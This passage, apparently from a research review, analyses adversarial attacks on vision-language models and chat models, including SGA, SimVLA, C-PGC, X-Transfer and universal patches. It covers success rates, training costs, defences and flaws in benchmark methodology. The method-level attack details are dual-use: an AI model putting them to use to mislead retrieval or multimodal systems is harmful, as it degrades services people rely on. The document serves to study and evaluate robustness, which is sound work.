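C-PGC beats ETU in every comparison, but it also replaces a word in the caption, while ETU leaves captions alone. Tests with smoothed photos indicate roughly how much the word matters. When Fang and colleagues averaged neighbouring pixels before each search, the success rate from ALBEF to TCL fell from 62.11% to 29.61%, but the rate on CLIP-ViT barely changed, from 43.10% to 42.98%. Smoothing removes much of the pixel pattern but leaves the word in place, so the word probably accounts for most of the attack's success against CLIP. Smoothing may also cause some retrieval failures itself, which would hide part of the pattern's effect.

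ETU's reported rates also differ between papers. From ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, Fang and colleagues report 23.77%, but ETU's own paper reports 10.06%. Their figures for TCL are closer, at 29.92% and 32.98%. Some setting must have differed, so C-PGC's lead over ETU on CLIP is less certain than it appears in the table.

C-PGC also provides some of the missing evidence on whether wrong captions help an attack. Fang and colleagues replaced only the contrastive loss, using one that pushes the photo away from its own captions without pulling it towards wrong ones. The rate from ALBEF to TCL fell from 62.11% to 36.13%, but it fell by less than one percentage point on CLIP-ViT and by 3.5 points on CLIP-CNN. Pulling the photo towards wrong captions therefore seems to help mainly when the target model is closely related to the surrogate, as it did for HQA-VLAttack. The two losses also differ in mathematical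 form, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of the wrong captions.

Attacks on single photos achieve more with a small perturbation budget. With ALBEF as the source model, SimVLA's black-box average for text retrieval is 57.6% at 2/255, about four points above C-PGC's at 12/255. With CLIP-ViT as the source, C-PGC leads 38.1% to 33.6%. Fang and colleagues found that C-PGC becomes much weaker at 4/255, which they attribute to the pattern being too faint to carry enough information for different photos. C-PGC is therefore faster but changes the photo more visibly.

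### More surrogates for each pattern

X-Transfer, the method in *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025), trains with more surrogate models, drawn from a pool of up to 64 CLIP image encoders. It needs no captions because the loss only lowers the similarity between each altered photo and its clean version. The training photos come from ImageNet, and the perturbation budget is again 12/255.

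Measuring gradients on all 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer uses 16 at a time. For each encoder $i$, it computes the score

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

and picks the highest. $R_i$ is a running average of the similarity that remains after the attack, so it is high for encoders that the pattern doesn't yet fool. The other term favours encoders that it has rarely tried, where $n_i$ is the number of times it has picked encoder $i$ and $n$ is the total for all encoders. After 100 picks, an encoder with $R_i=0.3$ and 40 picks scores 0.78. One with $R_i=0.2$ and only 10 picks scores 1.16, so it goes first.

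Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on image-to-text and text-to-image retrieval, among other tasks. They report that X-Transfer beats ETU and C-PGC by a substantial margin on average across several target models. They also found that transfer improves as the pool of encoders grows, and that the selection rule isn't the main reason for the method's success. Even using one encoder per step works if the pool is large.

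That is useful for an attacker with limited computing power, because the computation each step needs depends on how many encoders the attack uses at once. Still, a pool of 64 CLIP encoders probably contains a close relative of almost any CLIP model, so success against other CLIP models is weaker evidence that the attack would work on a model such as ALBEF.

### When training pays off

The time saved on each photo has to cover the cost of training. If training costs $F$, a per-photo attack costs $c$, and applying the pattern costs almost nothing, the universal attack becomes cheaper after about

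$$n=\frac{F}{c}$$

photos.

The ETU and C-PGC papers don't give training times, but gradient passes can be estimated from their settings. ETU runs for 100 iterations with batches of 16 photos, and needs at least three gradient passes per photo for the three parts of its loss. The total is at least 4,800 passes if an iteration covers one batch, or at least 300,000 if it covers all 1,000 photos. C-PGC trains on 30,000 photos for 40 rounds, with five sizes of each photo, which takes six million passes for the image generator alone.

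SGA uses 50 gradient passes per photo. ETU would therefore need fewer total passes than SGA after about 100 or 6,000 photos, depending on what counts as an iteration, and C-PGC after about 120,000. These are lower bounds because they leave out computing the clean photos' embeddings and training C-PGC's text generator.

*Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports the only measured training time, but for a different kind of universal attack. It trains a square patch that covers 3% of the photo in the bottom right corner. For each training photo, the method finds the smallest change that pushes the embedding past the boundaries with its ten nearest wrong captions, and adds that change to the patch. The distance to a boundary is roughly the right caption's lead over the wrong one divided by the length of that lead's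 gradient, so a lead of 0.1 and a gradient of length 2 give a distance of 0.05. The method also adjusts the patch so that captions rank the wrong photos first.

Fifty passes over 1,000 photos took about 18 hours on one RTX 4090 but used only 2,430 MB of memory. SGA could attack roughly 20,000 photos in that time at the speed Ren and colleagues measured on an RTX 3090. The RTX 4090 is faster, so the break-even point on the same GPU is probably higher.

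On CLIP-ViT, the model it was built for, the patch cut image-retrieval R@1 from 62.12% to 0.06% on Flickr30K and from 33.07% to 0.18% on MSCOCO. By the earlier formula, the Flickr30K drop means an attack success rate of at least 99.9%. But these are white-box results, and anyone who looks at the photo will notice the patch because its pixels can take any value.

For the usual test set of 1,000 photos, C-PGC and the patch take more time to train than they save. They are worth training for very large collections and for live camera images, where even three seconds per photo is too long. A pattern can also save time from the first photo if someone else has already trained it, and Huang and colleagues have published a set of theirs. C-PGC's results suggest that a pattern trained on one collection keeps most of its effect on another. When Fang and colleagues trained on MSCOCO and tested on Flickr30K,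 the attack success rate for text retrieval, transferring from ALBEF to TCL, fell only from 62.11% to 58.90%.

Reusing a perturbation also helps the defender, because every altered photo contains the same pattern. A search service that finds the pattern once can look for it in all its other photos.

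## What a successful attack shows about the target model

The attack success rate counts a query as broken whether the altered photo or the altered captions caused the failure. The cause affects what the failure shows about the target model, because replacing a word can change what a caption means, while the pixel changes don't alter what a photo shows.

### How much comes from words and how much from pixels

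Lu and colleagues crafted attacks on ALBEF and tested them on CLIP-ViT. In text retrieval at R@1, PGD, which changes only pixels, succeeded on 8.96% of queries. BERT-Attack, which only replaces words, succeeded on 29.33%, and SGA, which changes both pixels and words, succeeded on 33.38%.

Those are three different attacks, so SGA's own halves give a cleaner split. Even then, the answer depends on the order. SGA's words alone break 27.24% of the queries, but adding them to its altered photos raises the rate by only 22.46 points, from 10.92% to 33.38%. A fair way to divide the credit is to average the two. If pixels alone achieve $p$, words alone achieve $w$ and both together achieve $b$, the words contribute

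$$\frac{w+(b-p)}{2}.$$

For SGA on CLIP-ViT, that is 24.85 points, or about three quarters of the total. The table applies the same formula to other cases at R@1, including RAO, which Shen and colleagues tested with each half removed. All rates are in per cent:

| Attack | Surrogate and target | Pixels only | Words only | Both | Share due to words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA, TR | ALBEF to CLIP-ViT | 10.92 | 27.24 | 33.38 | 74 |
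| SGA, TR | ALBEF to CLIP-CNN | 12.52 | 27.97 | 34.93 | 72 |
| SGA, TR | ALBEF to TCL | 21.18 | 12.64 | 45.42 | 41 |
| RAO, TR | CLIP-ViT to TCL | 13.91 | 20.13 | 33.83 | 59 |
| RAO, IR | CLIP-ViT to TCL | 18.71 | 40.38 | 53.00 | 70 |

Changes to the image account for most of the attack's success only when it transfers from ALBEF to TCL, which have the same architecture. In the other cases, changes to the text account for most of it, even though RAO's image attack is among the strongest at this perturbation budget.

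Words matter even more when the attack may replace several. These are Ren and colleagues' text-retrieval rates for SimVLA from ALBEF, with the pixel budget fixed at 2/255, in per cent:

| Words replaced | CLIP-ViT, R@1 | CLIP-ViT, R@10 | TCL, R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.52 | 17.58 | 63.65 |
| 2 | 69.33 | 39.84 | 80.40 |
| 3 | 83.93 | 56.61 | 92.20 |
| 4 | 89.57 | 70.33 | 96.10 |
| 5 | 93.87 | 78.35 | 98.21 |

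SimVLA pushes all of a photo's captions out of the top ten for more than three quarters of the queries when it replaces five words. But a typical caption has only about eleven words, an estimate based on how often two random picks from a caption land on the same word (9.37% of the time). Replacing five of them rewrites almost half the caption, and even an ideal model might not be able to tell which photo it originally described.

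Image captioning tests the effect of the pixels alone, because the model receives a photo and no text. Shen and colleagues used ALBEF to compute altered photos, had BLIP describe them, and scored the descriptions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with captions written by people and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. BLIP scored 133.02 on unaltered photos, 115.45 on photos altered by SGA, 114.04 on those altered by SimVLA and 104.58 on those altered by RAO. The pixel changes therefore lowered the score by 13% to 21% on a model that wasn't used to compute them.

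SimVLA's 21-point lead over SGA in text retrieval probably comes mostly from its choice of words when altering captions. In Ren and colleagues' tests of transfer from ALBEF to BLIP, which include altered captions, SimVLA broke 57.18% of text-retrieval queries and SGA broke 36.07%. In the captioning tests, which use only the altered photos, SimVLA harmed BLIP's descriptions hardly more than SGA did. The comparison isn't exact because the retrieval tests used Flickr30K and the captioning tests used MSCOCO.

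### Captions that are no longer true

The supplement to *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* shows ten randomly selected captions before and after SADCA changed them. In four of them, "yellow vest" becomes "smart vest", "white fence" becomes "white yellow", "baseball catcher" becomes "baseball lego", and "cleaning windows" becomes "starts windows". None of the ten replacements is a synonym. Some make the caption false, some make it ungrammatical, and some, like "smart vest", mainly remove information.

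If an attack changes the caption of a photo of a catcher so that it mentions a lego, the caption matches the photo less well, and a good model should lower their similarity score. A benchmark that counts the resulting retrieval failure as a successful attack is partly measuring whether the model detects the mismatch.

This objection is strong, but it applies more to the similarity than to the rank. To break a query, the attack must make a wrong item score higher than the right one, even though the rest of the caption is still there. The vest caption still describes a man in the street displaying information about bicycle safety. Someone who saw the photo and searched through 5,000 captions would probably still pick it, so a model that ranks a caption about something else higher has made a mistake. "A group of snowmobile riders gather in the snow" is a less clear case. Without the word "snowmobile",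 which the attack replaced with a full stop and "watch", the caption could fit several other winter photos just as well.

A useful test would measure how often people can still match the altered captions to their photos. No one seems to have published results from such a test, or any human ratings of altered retrieval captions.

Among studies of image-text attacks, *VLATTACK* (2023) comes closest to checking with people whether an attack leaves the correct answer unchanged. It attacked a model that answers questions about pictures and had three crowdworkers judge each of 650 sampled answers. The workers saw the original question rather than the altered one, so if the attack had changed "What colour is the dog?" to "What colour is the cat?", a correct answer about the cat would have looked wrong to them. Their judgments can therefore confirm that the answers changed, but not that they should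 have stayed the same.

### Whether the limits on words protect the meaning

These attacks change only one word, which is the usual justification for them. Most of the caption stays intact, but the changed word can still matter a great deal to its meaning.

Ren and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each replacement word and the original. The average was 0.942 for SGA, 0.943 for DRA and SA-AET, and 0.951 for SimVLA, so the replacements appear to be close synonyms. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes that a change preserves meaning if human judges on average at least "agree" that it does, and a word similarity of about 0.90 has been suggested as the equivalent threshold.

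The two scales may not be comparable, however. The 0.90 refers to counter-fitted word vectors, which are adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. Ren and colleagues don't name the encoder behind their scores, and in some embedding spaces nearly all pairs of words score above 0.9, even unrelated ones. SGA and SADCA both take their candidates from BERT, so SGA's replacements are unlikely to be much closer in meaning than "smart" is to "yellow". Comparing 0.94 with the average similarity of random word pairs under the same encoder would show whether it is high.

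RAO and HQA-VLAttack are more likely to preserve a caption's meaning, because they take most of their replacement words from counter-fitted vectors. But their similarity threshold of 0.4 is far below 0.90.

Human ratings from text classification suggest that a counter-fitted similarity threshold of 0.4 is too low to preserve meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed crowdworkers 100 word replacements from each of four attacks and asked whether each one preserved the meaning. The changed word was highlighted in an eleven-word window, about the length of a caption. The average rating was above "somewhat agree" for only 7% of BERT-Attack's replacements and 24% of those from TextFooler, which requires a counter-fitted similarity of at least 0.5. Unless captions are very different from reviews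 and news, most replacements that pass the looser 0.4 threshold probably change the meaning too.

The attack also tends to choose replacement words near the minimum similarity allowed. Hauser and colleagues found that all four attacks favour replacements with low similarity, presumably because a word with a different meaning usually does more damage. When they required a similarity of at least 0.5, BERT-Attack's success rate on news articles fell from 79.43% to 20.72%, so most of its success had depended on words that weren't even loose synonyms.

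In HQA-VLAttack, by contrast, taking candidates from counter-fitted vectors made the attack stronger, although a strict limit on changes in meaning should make it weaker. This is probably because the 0.4 threshold lets in more candidates than the ten that BERT supplies, so the attack has more chances to find a damaging word.

The classification results may be somewhat too pessimistic for retrieval. Hauser and colleagues' version of BERT-Attack considers 48 candidates per word, so it can choose words further down BERT's list than the retrieval attacks do. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) also reports poor ratings, with an average of 2.11 out of 4 for preserving meaning, but its word-based attacks can change several words per text.

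Text retrieval has some protection against the objection as well, because each photo has five captions. Suppose each altered caption keeps its meaning with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the five does is

$$1-(1-q)^5.$$

If 7% of the captions altered by BERT-Attack keep their meaning, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of an image's five captions is still accurate is 30%. With TextFooler's 24%, it is 75%. A search that fails even though one of the captions is still accurate is a real error. The share of successful attacks that leave an accurate caption is probably lower than these figures, since an attack is more likely to succeed when all five captions have lost their meaning. In image retrieval the query is a single caption, so the objection that the attack changed the caption's meaning applies fully.

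### Compressing the photo or deleting the word

Ren and colleagues also tried to undo the attacks before the search. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and bit reduction rounds each pixel value to one of fewer levels. If the levels are 8 steps apart, for example, values of 121 and 123 both become 120, and the difference between them disappears. These are the text-retrieval rates from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT at R@1, in per cent:

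| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Bit reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.39 | 32.64 | 33.01 |
| DRA | 36.69 | 34.60 | 34.97 |
| SA-AET | 37.81 | 37.06 | 35.71 |
| SimVLA | 52.52 | 49.69 | 50.67 |

Neither defence helps much. The largest drop, for SimVLA under JPEG compression, is 23 queries, little more than one unpaired standard error. Ren and colleagues attribute the small effect to the models' reliance on the match in meaning between photo and text, which makes small pixel distortions less important.

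A simpler explanation is that the defences don't change the captions. Even if JPEG compression completely removed SGA's pixel changes, the altered words would still make about 27% of the queries fail. CLIP-ViT is therefore a poor model for testing an image defence. TCL would be better because pixel changes contribute more to attacks on it, as the test of C-PGC with smoothed photos showed.

Compression can also cause failures by itself. The rates under JPEG compression and bit reduction all correspond to whole numbers of queries out of 815, the number that CLIP-ViT answers correctly with no attack and no defence, so a query that fails because of compression alone counts as a success for the attack. Testing compressed but otherwise unaltered photos would show how often that happens.

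The text defences are more revealing. They assume a defender who knows exactly which word the attacker replaced. Swapping that word for a random string lowers SGA's rate from 32.39% to 30.31%. Deleting it lowers the rate to 27.85%. (The results table labels both defences "substitution", but the lower figures are presumably for deletion, which the text describes.)

Deleting the word the attacker inserted fixes only 37 of the 264 queries that SGA breaks. The altered photos account for some of the remaining failures, but SGA's photos alone break only about 11% of queries. Most of the damage seems to come from losing the original word, and the choice of replacement matters much less. This is likely because BERT-Attack replaces the word whose absence changes the caption most. This result also weakens the idea that these attacks find words that are especially confusing to CLIP, since a caption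 without its most informative word is harder for any reader to match.

Hauser and colleagues tested a defence that doesn't need to know which word was altered. They trained a classifier on texts with some words randomly replaced by near-synonyms, then had it classify eight randomly reworded copies of each input and added up the scores. TextFooler's success rate on news articles fell from 84.99% to 3.93%, and accuracy on unaltered articles fell by less than one point. A similar defence might protect a retrieval model against near-synonym replacements, but it couldn't recover the original word when the replacement has an unrelated meaning, such as "lego" for "catcher" in a baseball caption.

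### Models trained to resist altered images

TeCoA and FARE are methods for making CLIP more robust by fine-tuning its image encoder on adversarial images. TeCoA trains the encoder to keep matching an altered image to the right text, while FARE trains it to keep the altered image's embedding close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image.

Ren and colleagues report that SGA, with ALBEF as the source model, succeeds more often on TeCoA (58.00%) and FARE (41.60%) than on ordinary CLIP-ViT (32.39%). SimVLA's rates are 64.60% on TeCoA and 52.20% on FARE, compared with 52.52% on CLIP-ViT. Taken at face value, these results mean that the training made CLIP easier to attack, although one would expect the opposite.

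The percentages probably have different denominators. All the text-retrieval rates on TeCoA and FARE are multiples of 0.1%, and all the image-retrieval rates are multiples of 0.02%. This fits rates calculated over all 1,000 photos and all 5,000 captions, including queries that had failed before the attack. The 32.39% on ordinary CLIP-ViT is 264 out of the 815 queries it answered correctly before the attack.

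On the same basis, ordinary CLIP-ViT's failure rate would be much higher, at most 44.9%. It fails on 185 of the 1,000 photos without any attack, and SGA breaks another 264, though the attack may also turn a few wrong answers into right ones. FARE's 41.60% is then slightly better than ordinary CLIP-ViT's rate, rather than nine points worse.

TeCoA's 58.00% is still higher, but robust training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. If $F$ is the share of all queries that fail after the attack and $R$ is the recall before it, the attack success rate is roughly

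$$\frac{F-(1-R)}{R},$$

ignoring lucky gains. Ren and colleagues don't give $R$ for either model. The table shows what SGA's rate would be for three possible values, in per cent:

| Recall before the attack | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 47.5 | 27.0 |
| 70 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 30.0 | 2.7 |

SGA would break a slightly smaller share of TeCoA's correct answers than of ordinary CLIP-ViT's if TeCoA's clean recall were 60%, but a much larger share if it were 80%. Without the clean recall, the published figures can't show whether TeCoA's training helped.

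SGA alters captions as well as images. TeCoA and FARE change only the image encoder, so they offer no direct protection against a replaced word, even if the encoder completely ignores SGA's pixel changes. Robust training could make the altered captions more effective if it narrows the gap in similarity score between the right match and its closest competitor.

Some evidence suggests that the altered captions cause these results. DRA and SA-AET choose their captions by nearly the same rule but alter photos differently, and their text-retrieval rates are within a point of each other on both robust models. SGA's rates on those models are about three to five points higher than theirs, although its rate on ordinary CLIP-ViT is lower. Testing TeCoA and FARE with altered photos and original captions would measure how well they resist altered photos, which is what they were trained to do.

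### Asking chat models whether the pair matches

Ren and colleagues also tried the attacks on large multimodal models, the kind of chat model that accepts pictures as well as text. They computed the examples on ALBEF, gave each model an altered photo with its altered caption, and asked whether the two matched. Most models received 5,000 pairs, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 received the first 1,000 because of the cost. An attack succeeded if the reply contained the label for a mismatch. The success rates are in per cent:

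| Model | SGA | DRA | SA-AET | SimVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.60 | 51.12 | 51.38 | 70.58 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 91.08 | 90.14 | 90.20 | 94.12 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 68.57 | 61.58 | 61.44 | 72.43 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 47.44 | 22.86 | 22.66 | 49.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.70 | 32.20 | 31.50 | 56.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.03 | 19.57 | 19.24 | 45.16 |

SimVLA scores highest on every model, but the test counts a correct answer as a success for the attack. The models were prompted to accept small differences and to report a mismatch only if a main object or key attribute was clearly absent or contradicted. A caption about a baseball lego meets that condition, so GPT-5.5 would be right to reject it whether or not the attack had altered the image.

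This makes it hard to use the scores to measure robustness. Ren and colleagues conclude that the GPT-5 models are more robust than the GPT-4.1 models. That may be true, but a model would also score lower if it missed the altered word or accepted it more readily. GPT-5.4 rejected more of SimVLA's pairs than GPT-5 Mini did, which could mean that the attack fooled it more often or that it was more sensitive to details in the captions.

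The captions probably explain most of the differences between attacks too. DRA and SA-AET score within one percentage point of each other on all six models in the table, even though their image attacks differ. SGA scores about twice as high as either on GPT-5.5, a gap of more than 20 points. Stronger pixel changes probably don't explain SGA's lead, since SA-AET's photos harmed BLIP's descriptions more than SGA's did. The average word similarity is almost the same for all three attacks, so it isn't clear why SGA's captions would produce so many more rejections.

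The test also has no baseline for unaltered pairs. Some Flickr30K captions are vague or slightly wrong, and a strict model will reject them. GPT-5 has rejected nearly a quarter of unaltered Flickr30K pairs when asked a yes-or-no question about them. LLaVA-Mistral's rates of over 90% for every attack would mean little if it also rejected most of the original pairs.

Testing four versions of each pair would separate the effects of the photo and caption changes: both items unaltered, only the photo altered, only the caption altered, and both altered. If a model rejected 10% of the unaltered pairs and 12% of those with an altered photo, the photo changes would account for two percentage points. If it rejected 45% with both altered, almost all of the increase would come from the caption changes, and people would have to judge how many of those rejections were mistakes.

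A similar problem affects Ren and colleagues' test on visual entailment, where the model decides whether a photo supports a sentence. They count an attack as successful if the answer changes, even though the answer ought to change if the attack has replaced "dog" with "cat".

Pixel changes alone can mislead chat models, at least in selected examples. Liu and colleagues, who introduced HQA-VLAttack, show altered photos that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet described incorrectly when asked only to describe the image. SADCA's supplement has similar examples for newer models, made with a larger perturbation budget of 8/255. For one altered photo, GPT-5 described a child in a dark blue hood, Claude 4.5 a man with Māori facial tattoos, and Gemini 2.5 a man with short blonde hair and a plaid shirt. These descriptions are unlikely to all be right. Gemini also mentioned a "swirling, dream-like filter"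 over the whole picture, so the alteration was not invisible to it.
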